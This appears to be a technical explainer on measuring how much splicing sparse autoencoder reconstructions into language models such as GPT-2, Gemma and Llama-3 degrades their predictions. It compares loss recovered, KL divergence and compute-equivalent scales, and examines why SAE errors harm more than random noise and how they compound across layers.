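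The effect of zeroing also varies between layers, so two layers can rank differently by loss recovered than by how much the SAE raises the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Splicing in the SAE at layer 0 raised the loss by 0.078 nats, and loss recovered was 98.6%. At layer 1, the loss rose more, by 0.099 nats, but loss recovered was also higher, at 98.7%. At the last layer, the SAE raised perplexity by 48%, although loss recovered was 94.5%.

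Loss recovered therefore means little without the two losses used to calculate it. Readers can use those losses to calculate how much splicing in the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the model's loss, which doesn't depend on a baseline.

### How much training does a splice undo?

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale in 2024, based on the compute that developers spend on pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training. It works as follows:

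1. Train ordinary models of the same family with different amounts of compute and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Measure the loss of the spliced model.
3. Find the amount of compute at which an ordinary model would have that loss.
4. Divide by the compute used to train the original model.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" tested a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss by only 1.8% as much as replacing it with zeros, so the SAE is said to recover 98.2% of the loss. Even so, GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction was as high as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

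The fraction of loss recovered and the equivalent compute can differ greatly for the same splice because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, cutting compute to a tenth would raise the loss by only 12%. In the example where splicing raised the loss from 2 nats to 3, the SAE recovered 91% of the loss, but the equivalent compute would be (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%, of the original.

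On the same assumption, a given rise in loss represents more lost training in a better model. A rise from 4.5 to 5 nats would undo 88% of the compute, and a rise from 1.5 to 2 nats would undo 99.7%, although perplexity grows by the same factor in both cases. This difference is a reason not to compare the loss added by splicing directly between a weak model and a strong one.

The compute scale requires a loss curve for the model family, which outside researchers often lack, and the result is sensitive to that curve. Changing the exponent from −0.05 to −0.07 would raise the example's 0.03% to 0.3%. A damaged large model may also make different mistakes from an intact small one with the same loss. The 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes one SAE at one layer in a 2024 study and is weak evidence of how newer SAEs would score on newer models.

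### When loss and KL divergence disagree

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose that the original model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "rug" 30% and "sofa" 10%, and that the spliced model swaps the last two:

| Next word | Original model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | 60% |
| rug | 30% | 10% |
| sofa | 10% | 30% |

If the next word in the test text is "mat", the loss at that position is the same for both models. Their top choice is the same as well. Yet the spliced model would write "sofa" three times as often. KL divergence compares the full distributions, so it registers the change:

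0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.3) = 0.2 ln 3 ≈ 0.22 nats

Over a long text, the loss would usually register it too. Write t(v) for the true frequency with which token v follows this context. The expected splice cost is

Σ t(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)) = KL + Σ (t(v) − p(v)) ln(p(v) / q(v))

If the original model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the last sum is zero and the expected increase in loss from the splice equals the KL divergence. In the example, "rug" would come next 30% of the time and raise the loss by ln 3 nats, while "sofa" would come next 10% of the time and lower it by ln 3 nats. The average increase is again 0.22 nats. The two measures can therefore differ on average only if the original model's probabilities are wrong. Because KL divergence is never negative, a splice can lower the expected loss only in that case.

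KL divergence doesn't show whether a change improves or worsens the predictions. It can also be small even when the fault is serious. If the splice moved 5% of the probability onto nonsense tokens that the original model would almost never choose, and scaled down all the other probabilities to make room, the KL divergence would be −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats.

Top-1 agreement is easier to understand but cruder. If the probability of the top token fell from 98% to 40% and the other tokens gained in proportion to their original probabilities, the KL divergence would be 0.81 nats. The two models would still agree on the top token, provided that no other token rose above 40%. At a near-tie, a tiny change can count as a disagreement. Swapping the top two probabilities when they are 31% and 30% changes the top token but gives a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

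A steering experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how much top-1 agreement can understate the damage. They pushed activations along the directions of chosen latents and compared the outputs with those of the unmodified model. When they doubled the strength, top-1 agreement fell only from 72% to about 60%, while perplexity rose from about 1.4 times the unmodified model's to between 2.1 and 2.7 times.

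### Which splices cost the most?

Splicing in an SAE can raise the model's loss more at one site than at another, even when the SAEs reconstruct their inputs about equally well. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2. They measured the increase in loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens from the average. FVU was roughly the same at all three kinds of site, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

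They suspect the reason is the size of the error relative to the whole stream. Suppose an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream it joins, and both average to zero. With an FVU of 10%, the SAE's error is about 32% as long as the vector it reconstructs. The later layers therefore receive a stream with a 32% error if the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, but only about 3% if it reconstructs the MLP output, because the rest of the stream bypasses the SAE.

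McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found the same pattern in Gemma 3. The suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its SAEs have up to a million latents. For the 1B model, wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents did better. McDougall and colleagues show the trade-off as curves and don't state in the text how much splicing in an SAE harms the model's predictions, so it is hard to compare a single figure with those for other suites.

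Results from a June 2026 suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models seem to contradict the Gemma results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAEs on attention outputs recover the model's performance worst. The paper suggests that errors in attention outputs do more harm because these outputs depend more on relations between tokens.

The choice of measure may also explain the result. The paper calls it "delta LM loss" but describes it as the extent to which the spliced model recovers the original performance. If this is a fraction of the damage from deleting the activation, like loss recovered, attention outputs score lower for the same added loss, because deleting one does less damage. Suppose zeroing one attention output adds 0.1 nats of loss and splicing in a reconstruction adds 0.02, so the SAE recovers 80%. If zeroing the residual stream adds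 11 nats and splicing adds 0.2, that SAE recovers 98% even though it does ten times as much damage.

The Qwen3 results give more evidence that SAEs with better reconstruction don't always preserve the model's behaviour better. In the 1.7B model, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally improved recovery. In the 4B model, SAEs on MLP outputs explained noticeably less variance in the middle layers than SAEs on attention outputs, but recovered performance better. Recovery also varied with depth in the 1.7B model, where residual-stream SAEs recovered most of the performance in the first two layers, did much worse around layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved.

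*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and either 50 or 100 active latents. Its account of the training reports that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of latents that never fire, but doesn't report how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Much of the paper is about applications, such as suppressing a latent for Chinese text when a model drifts into Chinese in an English answer. Such a task doesn't require a good reconstruction, because one can add a latent's direction to the original activation without replacing the rest.

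Deng and colleagues left extreme activations out of the SAEs' training. In two of the models, these activations occur especially at the first token, so the measured damage to predictions could be far lower if that token's activation is left intact than if it is replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. Anyone who measures the damage from these SAEs should therefore state which tokens' activations were replaced.

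### Can a reconstruction be better than the original?

Zeng and colleagues report the unusual result that the model's loss fell when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. Their method, ScopeSAE, trains one SAE on activations from several layers and replaces each token's activation at only one of them. To choose the layer, it multiplies the activation at each candidate layer by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which estimates how much the log-probability would fall if that activation were zero. It then standardises the estimates across layers and picks the layer with the highest one. The SAE uses TopK and is trained only to reduce squared error.

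With 64 active latents in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, splicing in ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, raising the typical probability of the right token by 22%. Loss recovered was 103%. On the compute scale, the spliced model would count as having had more training than the original. The other measures look quite different:

| SAE | Splice cost (nats per token) | Normalised squared error | KL divergence (as reported) |
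|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 0.24 | 495 |
| TopK at layer 11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.11 | 0.17 | 83 |

RouteSAE is an earlier method that learns which layer to use for each token. Splicing it into the model raises the loss slightly more than splicing in TopK, but its KL divergence is lower, so even these two rank differently on the two measures. ScopeSAE has by far the lowest loss of the three and the highest KL divergence. The paper doesn't state the units of the KL figures. Training divides the KL term by the number of passages in a batch, so the figures may be sums over passages of 512 tokens. If so, they come to about 0.97 nats per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for TopK.

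The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer. To test whether this explained the lower loss, Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top guess instead and retrained the SAE. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction still lowered the loss, by 0.206 nats. Layer selection alone doesn't produce the effect either. When they applied the same selection rule to separate SAEs trained at each layer, splicing raised the loss by 0.081 nats.

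The lower loss is therefore probably real, but it doesn't mean the spliced model behaves like the original. In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned ScopeSAE's decoder to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. KL divergence dropped from 495 to 98, but the splice cost rose from −0.20 to +0.07, so the improvement in loss disappeared as the match got better.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence measures departure from the original model, but they argue that ScopeSAE's high value reflects sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction. The breakdown by token supports this. The loss fell by 0.438 nats where the original model's top guess was right and rose by 0.144 nats where it was wrong.

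Sharpening a model's predictions can lower the loss without adding any knowledge. For the model that gives "mat", "rug" and "sofa" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The KL divergence between the original and sharpened predictions is 0.12 nats, whichever word comes next. If the three words occur as often as the original model predicts, the loss rises by the same 0.12 nats. But if the original was underconfident and "mat" really comes next 80% of the time, "rug" 15% and "sofa" 5%, the loss falls by 0.07 nats.

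Something similar may have happened with ScopeSAE. The effect appeared in all four models that Zeng and colleagues tested, but all four were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), while the test text came from ordinary web pages, so the models' probabilities may have been a poor fit for it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which also had the highest KL divergence, splicing lowered the loss by 1.15 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 3.2. A useful control would be to sharpen the original model's output probabilities directly, with no SAE, and see how much of the gain remains.

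Zeng and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the SAE leaves out parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. They split the SAE error into a part parallel to the gradient of the next token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11 nats, and adding the perpendicular part back raised it by 0.33.

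However, "perpendicular to the gradient" means only that a very small step in that direction barely changes the log-probability. The part that the SAE omits is not small, and restoring it changed the loss by a third of a nat, so the later layers must respond to it. It may make the model worse at predicting web text, but it still contributes to the model's predictions. On these measurements, an ordinary TopK SAE approximates the original model better than ScopeSAE does, even though ScopeSAE has the lower loss.

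## Why can an autoencoder's error do more harm than random noise of the same size?

As in the toy choice between "are" and "is", the harm an error does depends on its direction as well as its length. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so most of it lies in directions that the later layers barely respond to. An SAE's error is not random, and a larger share of it can lie in directions to which the model is sensitive.

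### Gradient and curvature

Splicing replaces the activation x with x − ε, where ε is the SAE error. For a small error, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

L(x − ε) ≈ L(x) − g · ε + ½ εᵀ H ε

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss along each coordinate, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. The gradient term can raise or lower the loss. At a single token it is often larger than the curvature term, which contains H, but over many tokens it tends to cancel. If the next tokens occur exactly as often as the original model predicts, the gradient averages to zero and only the curvature term is left.

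KL divergence has no gradient term in the first place. It is zero when ε is zero and it can't be negative, so ε = 0 is a minimum, where every slope is zero. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ εᵀ G ε, with G = Jᵀ Σ J

Here J describes how the model's scores for each token respond to a small change in the activation. The matrix Σ = diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities, converts changes in the scores into KL divergence. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared this formula with measured KL for small perturbations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

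Any such matrix G has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λᵢ. If sᵢ is the share of the error's squared length that lies along direction i, then

KL ≈ ½ ‖ε‖² Σ sᵢ λᵢ

An SAE's training loss penalises only ‖ε‖², not the sum. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) calls this an objective-metric mismatch.

Suppose 10 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream carry all the curvature, in equal amounts. Isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, puts an average of 1.3% (10/768) of its squared length in those ten directions. An SAE error of the same length that puts 5% there causes 3.8 times as much KL divergence as the noise, although the other 95% is harmless. An error entirely within the ten directions would cause 77 times as much.

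Real models have directions with a range of sensitivities, not just sensitive and insensitive ones. Picozzi found that the curvatures at the model's output fall off roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th. If that pattern held for all 768 directions, the top ten would account for about 41% of the total curvature. The curvature is more uneven in the early and middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

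Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found the same dependence on direction when they measured changes in loss. When they added random perturbations to activations, the length of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in loss, which varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The product of the perturbation and the gradient predicted the change better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

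This is compatible with the clean power law that Gao and colleagues found between squared error and average damage when they varied only the dictionary size. If a wider dictionary shrinks the error without changing the shares sᵢ, the KL falls in proportion to the squared error. Changing the number of active latents may also change the shares, in which case squared error alone no longer predicts the damage.

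### Reconstructions against noise in GPT-2

In March 2024, Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than noise, and described the results in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. The model was GPT-2 small, with publicly available residual-stream SAEs that had 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, and replaced the activations at one layer at a time with one of the following:

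- the SAE's reconstruction
- a random vector at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction
- a random vector with the same cosine similarity to the original, as long as either the original or the reconstruction
- the original activation, rescaled to the reconstruction's length
- the reconstruction, rescaled to the original's length

The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random vectors at the same distance from the original activation, depending on the layer. The increase in loss was also 2 to 4 times as large. Matching the noise by cosine instead of distance made little difference, because a random vector in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the activation. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the reconstructions, so the gap did not come from a few tokens with very high KL.

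For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the noise did slightly more harm. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's attention output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream, but noise of the same size also changes less there. In the quadratic approximation, shrinking both errors equally reduces both KL values by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The smaller gap therefore suggests that either the attention SAEs' errors point in less sensitive directions or the approximation fails for errors as large as those in the residual stream.

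The gap might have arisen because SAE errors at neighbouring tokens are similar and add up, whereas independent noise partly cancels. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages. The KL divergence was lower for every kind of replacement, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much as the noise at that token and, except in layer 11, at the next one. Errors that accumulate across positions therefore can't account for the gap.

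The gap in KL between reconstructions and random noise varies widely across tokens. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee compared the reconstruction's KL with that of 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as typical noise, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, so some tokens seem consistently hard for SAEs. The gap had almost no correlation with token frequency, so these weren't simply the rare tokens.

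### Is isotropic noise too gentle a comparison?

Several readers of Gurnee's post suspected that the random noise was unusually harmless, rather than that the SAEs were at fault. The most detailed comment argues from superposition that if a model computes with many more features than it has dimensions, its later layers must ignore small readings along each feature direction, because most of them are interference. Random noise of length e in 768 dimensions has a typical component of e/√768, or 3.6% of e, along any one direction, so every reading might stay below the threshold at which it affects the model's computation. An error of the same length along a few feature directions would exceed that threshold. On this view, the high KL is mild evidence *in favour* of SAEs, as it suggests that their decoder directions match the directions the model uses.

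Gurnee found the argument plausible but thought the spread between tokens complicated it. If the argument were right, the reconstruction should always land in the far tail of the noise results, but many reconstructions landed near the middle. The noise results should also vary little, but this objection is weaker because the amount of variation depends on the number of sensitive directions. With ten such directions, the share of the noise that falls along them would vary from draw to draw by about 44% of its average.

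A simpler version of the objection, which Gurnee had already listed as a possibility, doesn't involve thresholds. Real activations may occupy only part of the available space, and the rest may have no effect on the model's output. If activations occupied 500 of 1,000 dimensions, half of the noise's squared length would fall in dimensions that have no effect. An error confined to the 500 occupied dimensions would then do twice as much harm as noise of the same length.

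Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with noise that resembles real variation. One version uses the difference between two random points drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Another uses the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. Neither pair includes the activation being perturbed. Leaving it out turned out to be essential, because moving an activation towards another one, as an earlier study did, partly subtracts the original and does more harm than the other perturbations.

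Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions do much more harm than isotropic noise. Most of the gap disappeared when they compared reconstructions with two more realistic kinds of noise, covariance-matched noise and differences between real activations. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents caused nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched noise, but the agreement varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. The comparison with differences between real activations is safer because a few extreme tokens can dominate GPT-2's covariance, though both kinds of noise gave almost identical results at layer 6.

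So the SAE errors in GPT-2 are roughly as harmful as ordinary differences of the same length between activations. This makes the harm less mysterious, but it is still a poor result for the SAEs. If an SAE captured what matters most to the model and left out the rest, its error would do less harm than an ordinary difference of the same length, and at most layers these errors did not do less harm.

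Lee and Heimersheim also extended the error vectors to various lengths. For standard SAEs, errors from sparser codes did more harm than errors of equal length from denser codes. A sparser code's error is therefore both longer and more harmful per unit of length. This would explain why Gao and colleagues' power law failed when they varied the number of active latents.

### Evidence from newer models

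Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the threshold idea in six more recent models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. It moved little for small rotations, then rapidly further as the rotation increased. Researchers call this flat region around a real activation an *activation plateau*.

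For each pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then looked for the angle at which the response passed a set threshold, both along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two. They modelled the response as depending on

w₁ |a₁|ᵖ + w₂ |a₂|ᵖ

where a₁ and a₂ are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. With p = 2, this is the quadratic formula again, and spreading a perturbation over two equally sensitive directions changes nothing. With p above 2, a mixture has to be longer than either pure perturbation to have the same effect, as one would expect if the model suppresses small readings along its feature directions.

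They measured p ≈ 2.3 for directions obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender or verb tense. For SAE decoder directions, which they tested only in Gemma-2-9B, p was smaller but still above 2. Random directions and principal components had p ≈ 2. The effect is modest. With p = 2.3, a perturbation spread evenly over 100 equally sensitive directions would have to be only 35% longer than one along a single direction to have the same effect. Sensitivity varies much more between directions, by up to a factor of about 70 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by KL divergence.

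Newer models therefore also respond more to some directions than to others, and SAE decoder directions appear to be among the privileged ones. But this experiment rotates activations towards chosen directions instead of splicing in reconstructions, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for newer SAEs. Zaher and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 cites the several-fold harm from earlier work but doesn't measure it. Gurnee's factor of 2.2 to 4.5 comes only from GPT-2, using SAEs from early 2024 with an L1 penalty.

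### Features that the dictionary lacks

The simplest reason for an error to point in a sensitive direction is that the dictionary is missing a feature. If no latent represents a feature, the error on every token with that feature contains the feature's whole contribution, along the direction that later layers use. One of Gurnee's readers proposed this explanation, and Gurnee thought something like it was probably happening.

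Removing latents one at a time imitates such an omission. Picozzi did this 303 times with a TopK SAE on Pythia-410M and compared the measured KL with the quadratic formula. The formula ranked the removals almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the latent's value, which determines the length of the error. Length therefore predicts the harm from omitting a single latent well, but length and direction together predict it much better.

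The quadratic approximation can be inaccurate for larger omissions. It implies that removing a latent and doubling it should do equal harm, because the two errors are equally long and point in opposite directions. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which removing a latent did significantly more harm than doubling it. An SAE that leaves a feature out may therefore do more damage than one that exaggerates it by the same amount.

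If missing features matter, an SAE should do better when it has fewer features to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on text from a narrow domain with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and recovered more of the loss. This fits the explanation, but the errors also became smaller, so the result doesn't show that the remaining error points in safer directions.

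### Which part of the error harms the predictions?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error itself in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They model it as a sum of three terms:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + mistakes introduced by the SAE

Dense structure is the part of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The introduced mistakes are wrong values or slightly wrong directions for features that the SAE *has* learned. Nobody can observe these terms separately in a real model. As a substitute, Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error, and called its output the *linear error* and the rest the *nonlinear error*.

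They did this for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations, 97,000 of them held out for testing. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The share was smaller for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. A high share means the SAE reconstructs whole subspaces of the activation poorly, as expected if it lacks the features in them.

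As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active latents, even when width grew more than tenfold. If that trend continues, a bigger dictionary can supply missing features but can't remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of existing latents. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so poor selection of latents explains little of that error.

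Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error to test whether the nonlinear part consists of unlearned features. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error did slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. In simulations where they knew the true answer, the nonlinear error correlated strongly (0.90) with the mistakes the SAE introduced, but it also included a little of the dense structure, so the split is informative but imperfect.

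They then measured the harm from each part by splicing reconstructions into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each part recovered a share of the loss roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more than its share. Removing only one part would therefore leave the other's share of the damage.

Engels and colleagues compared the harm from the two parts but didn't include isotropic noise in the comparison, so both parts could still be several times as harmful as noise of the same length.

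### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty made the reconstructions from Gurnee's SAEs too short, but the shortening alone did almost no harm. When Gurnee kept the original activation's direction and gave it the reconstruction's length, the KL divergence was close to zero. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention block and MLP, so a uniform change in length mostly cancels out. Stretching the reconstructions to the original length made the KL divergence slightly worse because it moved them further from the original activations.

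Uneven shrinkage is harder to rule out. Suppose two latents should have the values 10 and 4, but the SAE returns 9 and 2. Multiplying the reconstruction by 1.11 restores the first value to 10 but raises the second only to 2.2, so the reconstruction's direction is still wrong. One of Gurnee's readers had found that correcting the scale of each latent separately required factors between 1 and 2, and Gurnee agreed that the length test doesn't cover this case. In Lindsey's experiment, dampening latents changed the outputs almost as much as removing them.

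Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the harm in newer designs. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs, are about 10% shorter than the original activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports minimal shrinkage in the same collection. The two findings are compatible because, when the cosine between a reconstruction and the original is 0.9, the error is smallest if the reconstruction is 10% shorter. Engels and colleagues also checked whether their linear error came only from this missing length. If it did, it would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

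### Dense and curved structure

A sparse code is an inefficient way to represent information that is present at every token. Gurnee gave the example of position in the text. GPT-2's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active latents on every token to encode position exactly, before encoding anything about the words. When training penalizes active latents, the SAE may represent a few such variables accurately and leave out others that the model needs.

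*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by adding a linear channel of rank 24 alongside the SAE, so that dense information could pass through without using latents. With this channel, the number of latents that fire on a large share of tokens fell by up to 84%, which suggests that those latents had been carrying the dense information. Although the channel uses only about 1% of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, removing the component it had absorbed raised the model's loss to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the 24 largest principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, raised the loss to only 2.8 times normal.

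Removal on this scale is much harsher than anything a reasonable SAE does. If the normal loss were 2.5 nats, 7.5 times that would be almost 19 nats, far worse than the 12.5 nats from guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The experiment shows that the model depends heavily on a few dense directions, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary SAE's error lies along them. An SAE can represent these directions quite well by using some of its active latents for them.

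Curvature in the activations, as distinct from curvature in the loss, could also leave an error that more latents don't remove. If activations lie along a curved surface rather than in a few flat directions, a sparse sum of fixed vectors has to approximate that surface piece by piece. Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that the geometry of each layer's activations helped to predict how quickly the error falls as the dictionary widens. On 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell, and the curvature governed how much remained at the largest width.

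These results help explain the *length* of SAE errors. Zaher and colleagues didn't calculate the matrix G or measure the effect on predictions, so it is still unknown whether the error left by curvature falls in sensitive directions.

### Do reconstructions fall outside the model's normal range?

A reconstruction might also do harm because the model never normally produces vectors like it, and later layers could respond to it erratically. Giglemiani and colleagues provide some evidence on this from GPT-2 small. They examined whether any combination of latents makes a realistic activation, or whether the latents must fit together in particular ways.

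The experiment used 1,000 prompts of ten tokens each. At layer 1, it moved the last token's activation towards a target in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the activation after the final layer changed fastest (the jump). The jump came sooner when the target was a real activation from another prompt than when it was a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so an early jump is a sign that the target resembles a real activation.

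They built two main kinds of synthetic target. In the simpler kind, they replaced each active latent with another that fires about equally often and kept its value. In the structured kind, they chose the strongest latent by how often it fires and its angle to the original strongest latent. They then chose the others so that their angles to the strongest latent matched those in the original activation. Giglemiani and colleagues also tested reconstructions of real activations:

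| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation from another prompt | 41.1 |
| SAE reconstruction of that activation | 41.5 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 43.5 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 49.6 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The simple synthetic activations behaved more like random points than like real activations. This suggests that the angles between latents matter, as well as having a plausible set of latents with plausible values. Even the structured synthetic activations only partly resembled real ones. When Giglemiani and colleagues added noise to them, the plateau around each was less pronounced than around a real activation.

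The SAE's own reconstructions did much better. As targets, they were almost indistinguishable from real activations, and they also had plateaus around them. This counts against the idea that reconstructions are unlike the activations the model normally produces, at least for one early layer of GPT-2 at the last position of short prompts. Later layers could differ, since SAEs may reconstruct them less accurately.

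An SAE's reconstruction can be a normal activation and still be the wrong one for the text. If the SAE drops the feature for negation from "The test was not positive", the result may closely resemble the activation for "The test was positive". Later layers would process it normally and predict the continuation of a different sentence. Isotropic noise of the same size rarely turns one meaning into another, and a model that suppresses small, scattered disturbances can remove much of its effect.

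## How does a small error grow across layers and across several autoencoders?

Each layer after the splice works from a residual stream that contains the SAE's error, so an error that starts small can be much larger by the time the model makes its prediction. A second SAE in a later layer has to reconstruct an already altered vector, and it adds its own error.

### How a layer passes an error on

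Write f(x) for what a layer adds to the residual stream, so that the layer turns x into x + f(x). After a splice it receives x − ε instead. If ε is small, the result is approximately

x + f(x) − (I + D) ε

The identity matrix I stands for the copy of the error that stays in the stream, and D describes how the layer's output responds to a small change in its input. After n layers, the error is

(I + Dₙ) … (I + D₂)(I + D₁) ε

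Each layer multiplies the error it receives by some factor, so the changes compound. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so 27 remain after a splice at layer 4 and one remains after a splice at layer 30. Over 27 layers, an error that grew by 10% per layer would become 13 times as large, while one that shrank by 10% per layer would fall to 6% of its original size. Real layers stretch the error in some directions and shrink it in others.

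A small error can change which positions an attention head copies information from. The head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two positions score 5 and 4, giving them weights of 73% and 27%. If the error lowers the first score by 2, the weights swap, and the head copies mostly from the wrong position. The linear formula predicts this kind of switch poorly. Even when the head attends to the right position, it copies an altered vector, because the splice has replaced the activations at every position.

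Later layers can also suppress an error. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured activation plateaus, where small rotations at layer 2 barely moved the activation near the end of the model.

### Llama-3-8B, layer by layer

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how the damage depends on where an SAE is spliced into the model. Their SAEs have 131,072 latents and appear to be EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, a public set for Llama-3-8B's residual stream. They spliced one SAE at a time and ran the model on 32-token passages of web text. Their figures are in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

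| Layer of the splice | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement (%) | Smoothed loss (bits) | HellaSwag accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | 0 | 100 | 5.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 10.7 | 40.3 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2 | 8.7 | 44.1 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 46.6 | 7.9 | 54.1 |
| 28 | 3.1 | 49.6 | 7.8 | 56.2 |
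| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0 | 6.2 | 58.2 |

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. To smooth the loss, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary before scoring them. A model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of 17.0 bits, so with a splice at layer 4 or 8 the model does only slightly better. Its top choice almost never matches the original model's, and a model that always predicted "the" would probably match more often.

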